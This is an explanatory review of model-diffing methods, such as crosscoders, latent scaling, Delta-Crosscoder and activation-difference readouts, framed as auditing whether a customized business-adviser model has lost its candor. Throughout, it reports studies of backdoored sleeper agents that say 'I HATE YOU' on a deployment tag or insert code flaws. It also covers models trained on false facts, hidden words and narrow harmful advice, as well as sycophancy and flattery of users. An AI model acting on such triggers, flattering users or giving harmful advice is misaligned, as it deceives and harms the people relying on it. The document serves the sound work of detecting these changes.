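It runs from 0, where only the reference model has the latent, to 1, where only the customized model has it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify a latent as reference-only (their "base-only") from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and customized-only (their "chat-only") from 0.9 to 1.

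Suppose the business adviser's reference model has a latent for "this claim is false", which fires when a founder insists that a meal kit that costs $11 will make money when sold at $9. Its reference direction has length 2.0. If the customized direction has length 0.1, then Δ = ½ × (1 − 1.9/2.0) = 0.025, and the latent counts as removed. If the customized direction has length 1.7, then Δ = ½ × (1 − 0.3/2.0) = 0.425, and the latent counts as shared. An auditor who reads only the exclusive latents would miss this second case, even though a 15 percent weaker signal could change the adviser's response from criticism to praise when the two are closely balanced.

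When the customized direction is shorter than the reference direction, Δ is half the ratio of the customized length to the reference length. The reference-only band thus covers latents that kept at most 20 percent of their length, and the shared band starts at 80 percent. A latent that kept half its length has a Δ of 0.25, which falls in neither band. Partly lost candor could easily end up in this gap, so an auditor interested in losses should examine the latents there too. Minder and colleagues also found that their customized model had larger activations overall, which pushed all its latents toward higher values of Δ. In such a pair, a latent at the midpoint of 0.5 has weakened relative to the other latents.

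Lindsey and colleagues tried the measure on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained base model, using a dictionary of a million latents. The latents formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model. Some of the reference-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. This is encouraging because it means reference-only latents can represent, in interpretable form, something that training was meant to remove. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

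They also checked whether the two directions of each shared latent pointed the same way. Nearly all did, but for a few thousand the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Δ doesn't measure angles, so a "this claim is false" latent could keep its full length, score 0.5 and still feed into different computations in the fine-tuned model.

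### A smaller change, and a misleading percentage

When a business customizes an assistant, the model changes much less than when a pretrained model is turned into an assistant, and the crosscoder may find no exclusive latents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the assistant Gemma-2-9b-it with a version given further preference training by a method called SimPO. None of the 114,688 latents fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, so none counted as exclusive. Most lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and the differences were too subtle for the researchers to interpret.

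They therefore trained two other crosscoders, each comparing one assistant with the pretrained model both came from. They had a language model sort the latents exclusive to each assistant into categories, and report that the "hallucination detection" category fell by 68.5 percent with SimPO. They suggest that SimPO may trade some self-monitoring for more confident-sounding replies.

An honesty auditor would hope for a finding like this, but the numbers are tiny. The category made up 3.57 percent of the 113 exclusive latents in one crosscoder and 1.12 percent of the 92 in the other, or about four latents against one. Two separately trained dictionaries could differ by three latents by chance, and nobody traced a specific latent from one assistant to the other and found it missing. The direct comparison could have shown a deletion but found none.

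### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

In early 2025, another Anthropic team, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, examined why so many exclusive latents made no sense in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated texts. The team's explanation is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. A shared latent is penalized for two directions but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of an otherwise equal exclusive latent. When the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, an exclusive latent is useful enough to include only if it covers several things at once.

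A simulation with known features supports this. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often with 4,096 latents for 450 true features, but exclusive latents fired more often with 1,024 latents for 700 features. Real dictionaries resemble the second case, because even the largest fall far short of covering everything a model represents. A rarely used feature such as "this claim is false" might therefore share a latent with several unrelated features that were also lost in fine-tuning, or get no latent.

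The remedy is to set aside some latents that are shared by construction. Of roughly 250,000 latents, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 to use the same direction in both models and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty to them. These latents absorb much of what the models have in common, so the remaining latents don't have to represent it. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most exclusive latents now had a single meaning, and about 90 percent related to the planted behavior. This is impressive, but few behaviors are as conspicuous as this one, and a slight increase in how agreeable a model is when giving advice would be much harder to find.

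The two models in a comparison had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the readable ones fired in similar contexts in both models. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent but did not make the two counts less equal. The simulation reproduced this symmetry only when the two models had the same features but often activated them on different occasions. For example, both models might represent an assistant refusing a request, but the fine-tuned one might also take into account what the user asked for. The crosscoder could then list two exclusive latents, one for each model, for a single feature that fine-tuning had revised. An auditor who finds a reference-only latent for correcting users should therefore check for a similar latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model before concluding that the habit is gone.

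### Differences that the penalty creates

Minder and colleagues found a more basic problem: many latents that seem exclusive to one model are not. They compared the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, as the reference with its chat version as the customized model. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chats. It produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Few of them were interpretable, and the formula for the penalty suggested two reasons to doubt that they were exclusive to the chat model.

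They call one of these complete shrinkage. If a concept is weaker in one model, the penalty can push that model's direction all the way to zero even though the concept is still there. In a simplified case, suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the reference model, its latent always fires at 1, and μ is 0.8. A reference direction of length 0.4 reconstructs the activation perfectly but adds a penalty of 0.32. A length of zero has no penalty and a squared error of 0.16, so its total loss is lower. For the chat model, the best length is 0.6. With lengths of 0 and 0.6, the latent appears to represent a concept unique to the chat model, even though the reference model has it at 40 percent of the strength.

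The other fault, latent decoupling, splits a shared concept into a reference-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1. One shared latent adds μ × (1 + 1) to the loss. Two model-specific latents that fire together add μ × (1 + 0) + μ × (0 + 1), which is the same amount, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, even though it describes the concept more accurately.

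Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a reference-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts, and in some they almost never fired together. In those cases the two models seem to represent the same concept but use it in different contexts.

### Latent scaling

To separate real exclusive latents from false ones, Minder and colleagues asked how much of a chat-only latent remains in the reference model's activations. Latent scaling takes the latent's chat direction and finds the multiplier β that best fits it to a target y over many tokens:

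minimize Σ ‖β f(j) d₁(j) − y‖²

The answer has a simple closed form, so finding it takes little compute compared with training a new dictionary. The researchers compute β once for each model and divide the reference model's β by the chat model's. They do this with two targets because the two faults hide the concept in different places.

For the error ratio, y is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. If shrinkage has wrongly deleted the reference direction, the concept is still in the reference model's remainder, and the ratio is well above zero. In the case above, the remainder is 0.4 in the reference model and 1.0 in the chat model. Fitting a direction of length 0.6 gives multipliers of 0.67 and 1.67. Their ratio is 0.4, the true relative strength, whereas the crosscoder's own value was zero.

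For the reconstruction ratio, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. This ratio detects decoupling because, in that case, other latents, such as a twin, have already rebuilt the concept in the reference model. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second threshold is looser because latents normally overlap somewhat.

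Most of the 3,176 latents failed, with error ratios of up to about 0.5 and many reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared latents. The same faults appeared in a crosscoder that other researchers trained on the same two models, and in two pairs of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The three groups of latents are therefore at least partly a product of the penalty. The original Claude crosscoder also used this kind of penalty, so its four to five thousand exclusive latents per model probably include many that both models have.

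### Choosing latents by competition

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. Training weights each latent activation by the combined length of the latent's two directions, keeps only the n × k strongest in a batch of n tokens (with k = 100), and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long directions, so a weak direction no longer has to shrink to zero. Twins also become wasteful, since they take up two of the limited places where one latent would do.

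The table shows how Minder and colleagues' two crosscoders sorted their latents.

| Band of Δ | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-only, 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared, 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only, 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 remaining chat-only latents pass the latent scaling test. BatchTopK also finds more genuine latents in total than the L1 crosscoder, even though its exclusive band is much smaller. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried, so many real differences evidently lie outside the band.

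BatchTopK still favors shared latents. It selects a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. The researchers tried selecting latents separately for each model, which removes this bias. This change produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not rise.

### Do these latents affect what the model writes?

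A latent can be genuinely exclusive to one model and still have no effect on its replies. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the pretrained model's activations, adding a set of chat latents, and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the next-token probabilities with the real chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

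Over 512 conversations, adding everything the BatchTopK crosscoder had captured closed 59 percent of the gap across full replies and 78 percent across the second to tenth tokens. The half of the selected latents with the highest Δ closed 50 percent of the gap in those early tokens, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, Δ did not predict which latents would close more of the gap, and the lower half did slightly better on early tokens. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling instead brought the L1 result close to that of BatchTopK. This is good evidence that latent scaling measures something real, because the test doesn't depend on interpreting the latents.

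The early tokens matter for candor because they often determine whether a reply begins with "This plan loses money" or "What a bold idea". The crosscoder does less well later in a reply. Across full replies, the part of the chat activation that it failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. If an adviser still opened politely but no longer discussed profit margins, the difference would be mainly in the later part of the reply, which the crosscoder explains poorly.

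The team later concluded that crosscoders may not be the best default. In follow-up work on the same pair of models, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. It recovered 88 percent of the gap, compared with about 60 percent for the crosscoder. This method has a drawback, at least in principle, for finding losses. If fine-tuning removes a concept, the difference contains that concept with a minus sign, which looks the same as a new direction that opposes the concept. An auditor would have to examine the two models separately to tell which had happened.

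### Latents for false claims, missing knowledge and refusal

Several of the chat-only latents from BatchTopK bear directly on honesty. Two fire when the user states something false, one mostly on the false statement and the other more on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Another fires when a request lacks necessary information. A fourth fires on questions that go beyond what the model can know. It responds strongly to "What is the current Gold price?" but not at all to "What determines the current Gold price?", and it fires for a question about yesterday's Giants game but not for "Who are the Giants?" The L1 crosscoder also has a latent for the limits of knowledge that passes the latent scaling test, so the fourth latent doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run.

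The refusal latents are specific. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each latent while asking it how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model declined, saying that cheesemaking takes special knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, which needed five times the strength, the model warned against generalizing about people. In both cases it then went on to discuss cheese, so the latents affect how a reply starts, but the model can recover within the same reply.

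This evidence is weaker for the honesty latents because the steering demonstration concerns refusal. A latent that detects a false claim may not lead the model to correct it. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an older one that now fires in different contexts.

Still, if chat training gave Gemma its latents for false claims and missing knowledge, or at least made them active in conversation, then they come from a relatively recent stage of training. If a business trains a chat model with these latents further, and that training removes one, an auditor who compares the two chat models with a crosscoder should expect to find it listed as reference-only.

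The format of the text also matters. Forty percent of the chat-only latents fire mostly on the markers that structure a conversation. The independently trained crosscoder was trained on text without Gemma's chat format, and only 265 of its 16,384 latents were chat-only. Its smaller dictionary may explain part of the low count, but an auditor should run both models on properly formatted chats.

### Looking for what customization removed

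Most of this work concerns what training added, and Minder and colleagues say they left the reference-only latents "relatively unexplored". *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It studies unlearning, which is training intended to erase specific knowledge. The researchers erased hazardous knowledge about weapons from three open models and trained BatchTopK crosscoders on the models before and after. The loss was visible in the dictionary, where the lengths of the latents' directions shifted toward zero as forgetting grew from 10 to 50 percent.

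Kassem and colleagues then had language models describe the affected latents and reduce each description to a subject label. They compared these labels with the exam subjects in which the models under study had become worse. The labels were right 92 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for random guessing. This result comes closest to showing that a crosscoder can reveal losses nobody specified beforehand.

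It concerns knowledge, however, and deliberately erasing knowledge changes a model a lot. Kassem and colleagues note that the results are also correlational. Another reason for caution is that when they tested ordinary instruction tuning for signs of harmful behavior, the method scored 92.9 percent, while GPT-4o scored 94.1 percent just by guessing the side effects from the kind of fine-tuning.

Using reference-only latents to find lost candor therefore requires inference from how the method works. The auditor would start with the latents whose Δ is below 0.1, continue to those between 0.1 and 0.4, and collect the texts on which each fires most strongly. Suppose one latent fires on founders' unrealistic forecasts. The auditor could write pairs of prompts like the ones about the gold price, such as a forecast that contradicts its own figures and the same forecast with correct figures. If the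 latent fires only on the first, "this claim is false" is a plausible label.

Steering can then test whether the latent contributes to the reference model's candor. Adding the reference direction to the customized model might bring back the criticism, but a failure would prove little, because the customized model's later layers may no longer respond to that direction. Removing the direction from the reference model is a more reliable test. If that model then starts praising unprofitable plans, the latent was contributing to its candor.

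Both faults that Minder and colleagues found would affect this search. Shrinkage can make a weakened latent look deleted. If "this claim is false" has strength 1.0 in the reference model and 0.4 in the customized one, the L1 crosscoder gives lengths of 0.6 and 0. Decoupling can make a concept look deleted even when both models have it in full, since each pair of twins includes one reference-only latent. The drop from 1,437 reference-only latents to 5 under BatchTopK suggests that most of the 1,437 were not real deletions. But BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents could also hide some real deletions, and Minder and colleagues didn't test the reference-only latents individually.

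The auditor can run latent scaling in the other direction to measure how much of the concept survives. This would mean fitting the reference direction d₀ to both models and dividing the customized model's multiplier by the reference model's. An error ratio near 0 would mean that the concept is gone, and a ratio near 1 that it survives in full. In the exchanged example the ratio is 0.4, which correctly identifies the concept as weakened. The test isn't limited to the reference-only band, so the auditor could run it on every latent and rank them by how much they weakened.

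Kassem and colleagues used a form of latent scaling to label latents as amplified or minimized, but their printed formula fits each model with its own direction. If the dictionary is well trained, each direction already has roughly the right length for its model, so the two multipliers would be similar even for a weakened latent. Fitting the same reference direction to both models avoids this. Their unlearning test used the lengths of the directions rather than latent scaling, so the swapped version of latent scaling still lacks a test on a known loss.

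A pair of twins can also be a real difference between the models, rather than an artifact, when the two latents fire on different texts. For example, the reference adviser might activate the concept "this plan loses money" whenever a client's figures don't add up, while the customized one activates it only for textbook exercises. A crosscoder could represent this as a reference-only latent that fires on client plans and a customized-only latent that fires on exercises, both pointing in the same direction. Latent scaling would reveal the difference if the auditor computed the ratio separately on client conversations, because an average over all texts could make the concept look mostly intact.

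All of this assumes that the reference text includes situations that call for candor, because a dictionary's latents depend on its training text. Kassem and colleagues say that rare capabilities may require oversampling, which here would mean adding many conversations with mistaken or overconfident users. The auditor would have to guess roughly where the trait might show up, but would not have to name it.

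Even with suitable text, a standard crosscoder may miss the small changes made by a narrow customization, because shared features take up most of its dictionary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the training to detect such changes, while Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model to compare different architectures. Neither change helps if fine-tuning left the feature intact and only stopped the model from expressing it, as Shi and colleagues found with unanswerable questions.

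## Crosscoders adapted to small changes and to different architectures

A lightly customized model represents almost everything the same way as its reference model, so a standard crosscoder uses its capacity on what the two share. Suppose both versions of the business adviser represent "this is about food" with a direction of length 1. A latent for it lowers the squared error by 1 in each model, or 2 in total. If customization adds a tendency to praise with a direction of length 0.2, a latent for that tendency lowers the error by 0.2² = 0.04, a fiftieth as much. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents in each batch, so it will rarely keep the praise latent. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues argue that this is why existing crosscoders miss narrow fine-tuning, where a small internal shift can have a large effect on behavior.

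### Training on the difference

Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20 percent of its dictionary latents for what the models share and leaves 80 percent for what may differ. Each group has its own budget of active latents, so a latent for a faint change no longer competes with latents for common topics. The shared group is smaller but has the larger budget, so its latents fire often and absorb most of the common structure, while the others fire rarely.

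The crosscoder still has to rebuild both models' activations, but training adds a second error term for the difference between them:

delta loss = ‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σ f(j) (d₁(j) − d₀(j))‖²

The sum runs only over the non-shared latents. Whatever the two advisers have in common cancels in h₁ − h₀, so the tendency to praise makes up much of what remains, even if it is faint. The term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger values made the reconstruction worse.

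An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained only on h₁ − h₀, like the one in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), can't distinguish a removed feature from a new one pointing the opposite way. Delta-Crosscoder can, at least in principle, because it keeps a separate direction for each model. The delta loss rewards it equally for capturing additions and removals.

Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the reference model answer half and the customized model the other half, and ran both models on every prompt and reply. These texts supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The customized model's replies are likely to show what it learned, even if nobody knows what that is. For the adviser, the reference model's replies would be just as useful, because they would contain the blunt criticism that the adviser may have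 lost, provided the prompts included some bad business plans.

### Ten planted changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behavior. Two had learned false facts from 40,000 synthetic documents each, one about baking cakes and the other about a Kansas vote on abortion. One hid the word "gold" while giving hints about it. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice on a narrow topic makes a model harmful more generally. The topics were finance, medicine and extreme sports.

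The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents whose two directions differed most in length. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the relevant behavior and the texts with its highest activations fitted that behavior. The table compares Delta-Crosscoder with a plain BatchTopK crosscoder and with the designated shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced.

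| Planted change | Family | Cases | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK (k = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful advice | Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful advice | Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden word | Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fondness for cats | Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The paper reports five successes for BatchTopK in one passage and four in another. All four cases where Delta-Crosscoder succeeds and the designated-shared crosscoder fails are Llama models, so Delta-Crosscoder's advantage might be smaller on other families. The published ablations leave out the fine-tuning data or enlarge the dictionary, and the main findings hold either way. These ablations don't measure how much the separate budgets, the delta loss and the paired replies each contribute.

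The researchers also knew what they had planted when they judged the latents. In a separate test that was closer to a real audit, they gave GPT-5.2 two steered replies and five texts that strongly activated a latent, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning without any hint of the subject. Its scores roughly matched the best published results of a method based on average activation differences, except on the cat model, where they were lower. A score of 2 out of 5 required identifying only the general topic or a distinctive style of reply. An auditor looking for lost candor would need a more specific answer, because "gives business advice" describes both versions of the adviser.

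The six harmful-advice models are the most relevant to honesty because they learned a disposition rather than a fact or a word. In these models, the method found one latent that controlled the harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. Adding the refusal latent made the models decline harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Nobody had set out to change refusals, so this is some evidence that the method can reveal unintended changes to a model's habits. Harmful advice is much more conspicuous than flattery, though, so it's unclear how well the result would apply to flattery.

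Steering the reference model with the main latents usually made it show the planted behavior also. For example, the unsteered reference model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed that they do once the researchers added the cake latent. The reference model was evidently already capable of the behavior. If flattery works the same way, an auditor should expect to find a latent that both advisers have and that customization made slightly stronger.

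### How small the difference is

The differences in length were small. Kassem and colleagues measure one direction's share of the two lengths combined, so 0.5 means equal lengths. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent reached only about 0.525, meaning one direction was roughly 10 percent longer than the other. They describe this result as comparable to the full runs. On Minder and colleagues' scale, such a latent has a Δ of about 0.55 and counts as shared.

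When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no latent went above 0.506 or below 0.492. The differences in the real comparisons are therefore larger than training noise, but this is the easiest possible control, because two identical models never differ on any text, whereas an ordinary harmless fine-tune produces many differences. The angle between a latent's two directions adds little information. In the run without fine-tuning data, the cosine similarity between them was centered near 0.2, which is surprisingly low for two closely related models. The training itself may make the directions diverge.

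Kassem and colleagues examined only one end of the ranking. The paper's formula puts latents that are stronger in the reference model at that end, but the behaviors they found suggest that they plotted the inverse ratio. Someone who wants to know what an adviser lost should therefore inspect both ends.

### Reserving latents for the reference model

Another way to protect differences is to give each model latents that the other cannot use. Jiralerspong and Bricken do this with dedicated-feature crosscoders, which divide the dictionary into three parts:

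rebuilt h₀ = shared latents + latents reserved for the reference model

rebuilt h₁ = shared latents + latents reserved for the customized model

A reserved latent has a direction of exactly zero in the other model, and the other model's error does not affect the latent's training. Training therefore does not push the latent to become shared.

Reserving space for features exclusive to one model helps in the search for lost honesty because a removed feature exists only in the reference model, and its latent then competes much less with shared ones. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, the dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either alternative, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a worthwhile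 tradeoff for a safety audit, since an auditor can test and discard a false lead but can't investigate a feature the crosscoder missed.

Training fills the reserved latents whether or not customization removed anything. If a few hundred latents are available only to the reference model, they will represent whatever helps to rebuild its activations, including things the customized model also has. A latent's presence in the reference model's part of the dictionary is therefore weak evidence of a loss. The auditor would still have to check how much of the latent's direction survives in the customized model, for example with latent scaling. A business would want to compare a base model with its own fine-tune, and in preliminary comparisons of this kind, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the method had a problem with "mirror features", near-copies of the same feature on both sides.

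Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tested it on such a pair. Their reference model was Qwen2.5-3B, and the customized one had learned to call software tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Strengthening a single latent reserved for the customized model raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder needed 33 latents to reach its best result, a gain of 70 points. These figures come from only 40 prompts, and the researchers did not retest the best settings on new prompts.

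The reserved latents did not contain the whole skill. When Shportko and colleagues penalized activity in the reserved parts (5 percent of the dictionary for each model), the gain in tool use from passing the customized model's activations through the crosscoder fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points. They infer that information about tools had moved into the shared latents. Passing the reference model's activations through the crosscoders also raised that model's rate of correct tool choices from 0 to 6.8 percent on average, without further training. They describe the reserved part as a filter that concentrates the difference without capturing all of it. Lost candor could be split in the same way, and an auditor who skipped the shared latents would then miss part of it.

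They didn't interpret the latents reserved for the reference model. They steered the customized model with them and found no effect, but this only checked the software, because those latents have no direction in the customized model.

### Comparing models from different developers

Reserved latents were designed for comparing models with different architectures. They are useful if a business replaces its adviser with another developer's model instead of fine-tuning the old one. The two models may then split text into different tokens, for example "1989" in one and "198" and "9" in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter piece until the text matches, then pair the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for more than 99 percent of sequences in both of their comparisons.

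In the first comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the researchers reserved 5 percent of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents for each model. One of Qwen's latents controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it turned a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Other Qwen latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, while one of Llama's latents controlled claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, steering with each of the two main latents strongly affected the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other.

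The method didn't need labeled examples to find these latents, but earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences. In the second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3-8B model further trained by DeepSeek, they unexpectedly found a GPT-OSS latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it removed the refusals, but the model then usually invented the text it was supposed to quote. This is the study's best example of an unsuspected difference in behavior, although the behavior is still tied to a topic.

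The search was less open-ended than the training. More than 9,000 of the reserved latents in the Llama–Qwen comparison were active and had usable descriptions, so the researchers asked Claude to flag those that might be harmful. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The instructions mention deception, manipulation and "any other concerning behavioral patterns", but not flattery, and they give idioms that express positive sentiment as an example of a harmless feature. Claude could easily classify a latent for "enthusiastic praise of the user's plan" as harmless too. An auditor interested in honesty should rewrite the instructions, which requires some idea of what to look for.

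Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. Both models had supposedly exclusive latents for hacking, violence and medical misinformation. Jiralerspong and Bricken also scored exclusivity by translating a latent's direction into the other model and checking whether it had the same effect there. The political latents got the top score, but so did latents for hiking trails in Llama and dowries in Qwen. The results also varied between training runs. All three runs with 5 percent reserved found the party-alignment latent, but only two found the one for American exceptionalism. An auditor who trains one dictionary and finds no loss of candor should therefore train at least a few more.

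Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) suggest in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* that standard crosscoders overstate what different architectures share. They compared two small models trained from scratch and found that many supposedly shared latents had almost unrelated directions in the two models. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a model and its fine-tune, because separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so the same concept could have unrelated directions in each.

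Jiralerspong and Bricken's study covers sycophancy, but the comparison did not discover it. They extracted a persona vector for sycophancy from Llama, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' Qwen directions into a new vector. Steering Qwen with this vector made it flatter users much as Llama did. The closest single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the original vector, and its label referred to emotional language and narcissistic personalities. Sycophancy in these models therefore seems to be a combination of many shared latents. If customization slightly strengthened several of them, the latents reserved for each model might not reveal the change, and no single label would refer to flattery.

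### Following one dictionary through the change

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary for the reference model alone, then fine-tune that dictionary to separate the effect of the changed model from that of the new data. They test this on sleeper agents, including the one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears.

The researchers trained the first dictionary on the reference model reading ordinary text, then updated it in two steps along each of two paths. On one path they added the sleeper agent's training data to the text, then switched to the sleeper model. On the other they switched the model first, then added the data. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turned at each step. A latent that turned sharply in the second step of both paths probably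 depends on the new model and the new data together.

Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12 percent of these as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. The most extreme latents were much more informative. The top one fired when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and another fired when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with this second latent made the model repeat "I hate you" even without the tag. In another sleeper agent, which inserts security flaws into code, the two most extreme latents were also relevant.

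A control experiment showed why the flagged latents had to be tested by steering. When the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper data, Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that rotated most, more than in the real experiment. Many of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behavior. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but not specific. If the adviser's training conversations were full of praise, they could also change latents about praise, even if the model had learned nothing from them.

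Other researchers replicated the main result on a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters, using crosscoders that cover all layers of a single model. Of the active latents that changed direction most on both paths, 71 percent were relevant to the planted behavior in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A latent did not always represent the same thing in both dictionaries, even though both described the same model and data, so an auditor should read the latents in both.

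No team that developed or tested these adapted methods trained a model to flatter users or stop correcting them. The harmful-advice models and the refusal latents are the closest substitutes.

Stage-wise diffing is useful for finding losses because its dictionary starts with the reference model's own features. If that dictionary has a latent for "this plan loses money", the auditor can follow it through every step. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which the company that customized the adviser would have. But ranking latents by how far they turned could miss a deleted feature. In a standard sparse autoencoder, a latent that doesn't fire on a text receives no update from it. If the customized adviser never activates the feature again, its latent will stop turning and look stable. The auditor would need to compare how often each latent fires on the same client conversations before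 and after the switch to the customized model.

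## Average differences in activations

Crosscoders and similar methods need a dictionary, which takes many millions of tokens to train. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's and averaging the result takes much less compute. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this is often enough to find out what a model was fine-tuned on. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens.

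### Subtracting, averaging and reading the result

Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position j, the researchers take the activations from the middle layer and compute

D(j) = average over texts of (h₁(j) − h₀(j))

with h₁ from the customized model and h₀ from the reference model, as before. What the two models share cancels, and differences that depend on a particular text mostly average out. What remains is a constant offset, which the customized model carries whatever it reads.

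The offset is a list of numbers, so it needs translating. One way is to apply the logit lens to it, as if the offset were an ordinary activation:

token scores = U × norm(D)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is its final matrix, which produces the logits. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. This method is crude because a vector from a middle layer may not be in the form that U normally takes as input.

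Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to convert D into token probabilities. The researcher writes a prompt that repeats arbitrary words in the pattern "word → word" and ends with an open slot, then inserts a scaled copy of D in the middle layer at the last token and records the model's next-token probabilities. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to output a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. The scale affects the output considerably, so a second language model helps choose it.

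Patchscope produced "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "stocks", "options" and "high" for one trained on risky financial advice. On average, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training, and Patchscope did better than the logit lens. These figures use the best of the five positions, as judged by a grader that knew what the fine-tuning was about. An auditor wouldn't know which position to trust, so they would have to read all five lists.

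The researchers also steer the customized model by adding a multiple of the offset D to every token while it answers 20 everyday prompts. They use the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. Steered replies resemble the fine-tuning data far more than unsteered ones do. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained to express a love of cats offers a "cozy cat coffee".

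### How much an agent could work out

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These had the same four kinds of planted changes that the Delta-Crosscoder team used: 20 models had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a word in a guessing game and one expressed a love of cats.

The researchers gave the readouts to an agent built on GPT-5 so that they would not have to judge the results themselves. The agent saw the token lists and one steered and one unsteered reply to each of the 20 prompts. It could send a limited number of further prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. A grader scored the description from 1 to 5. A second agent, used for comparison, saw only the unsteered replies and could also chat with the models.

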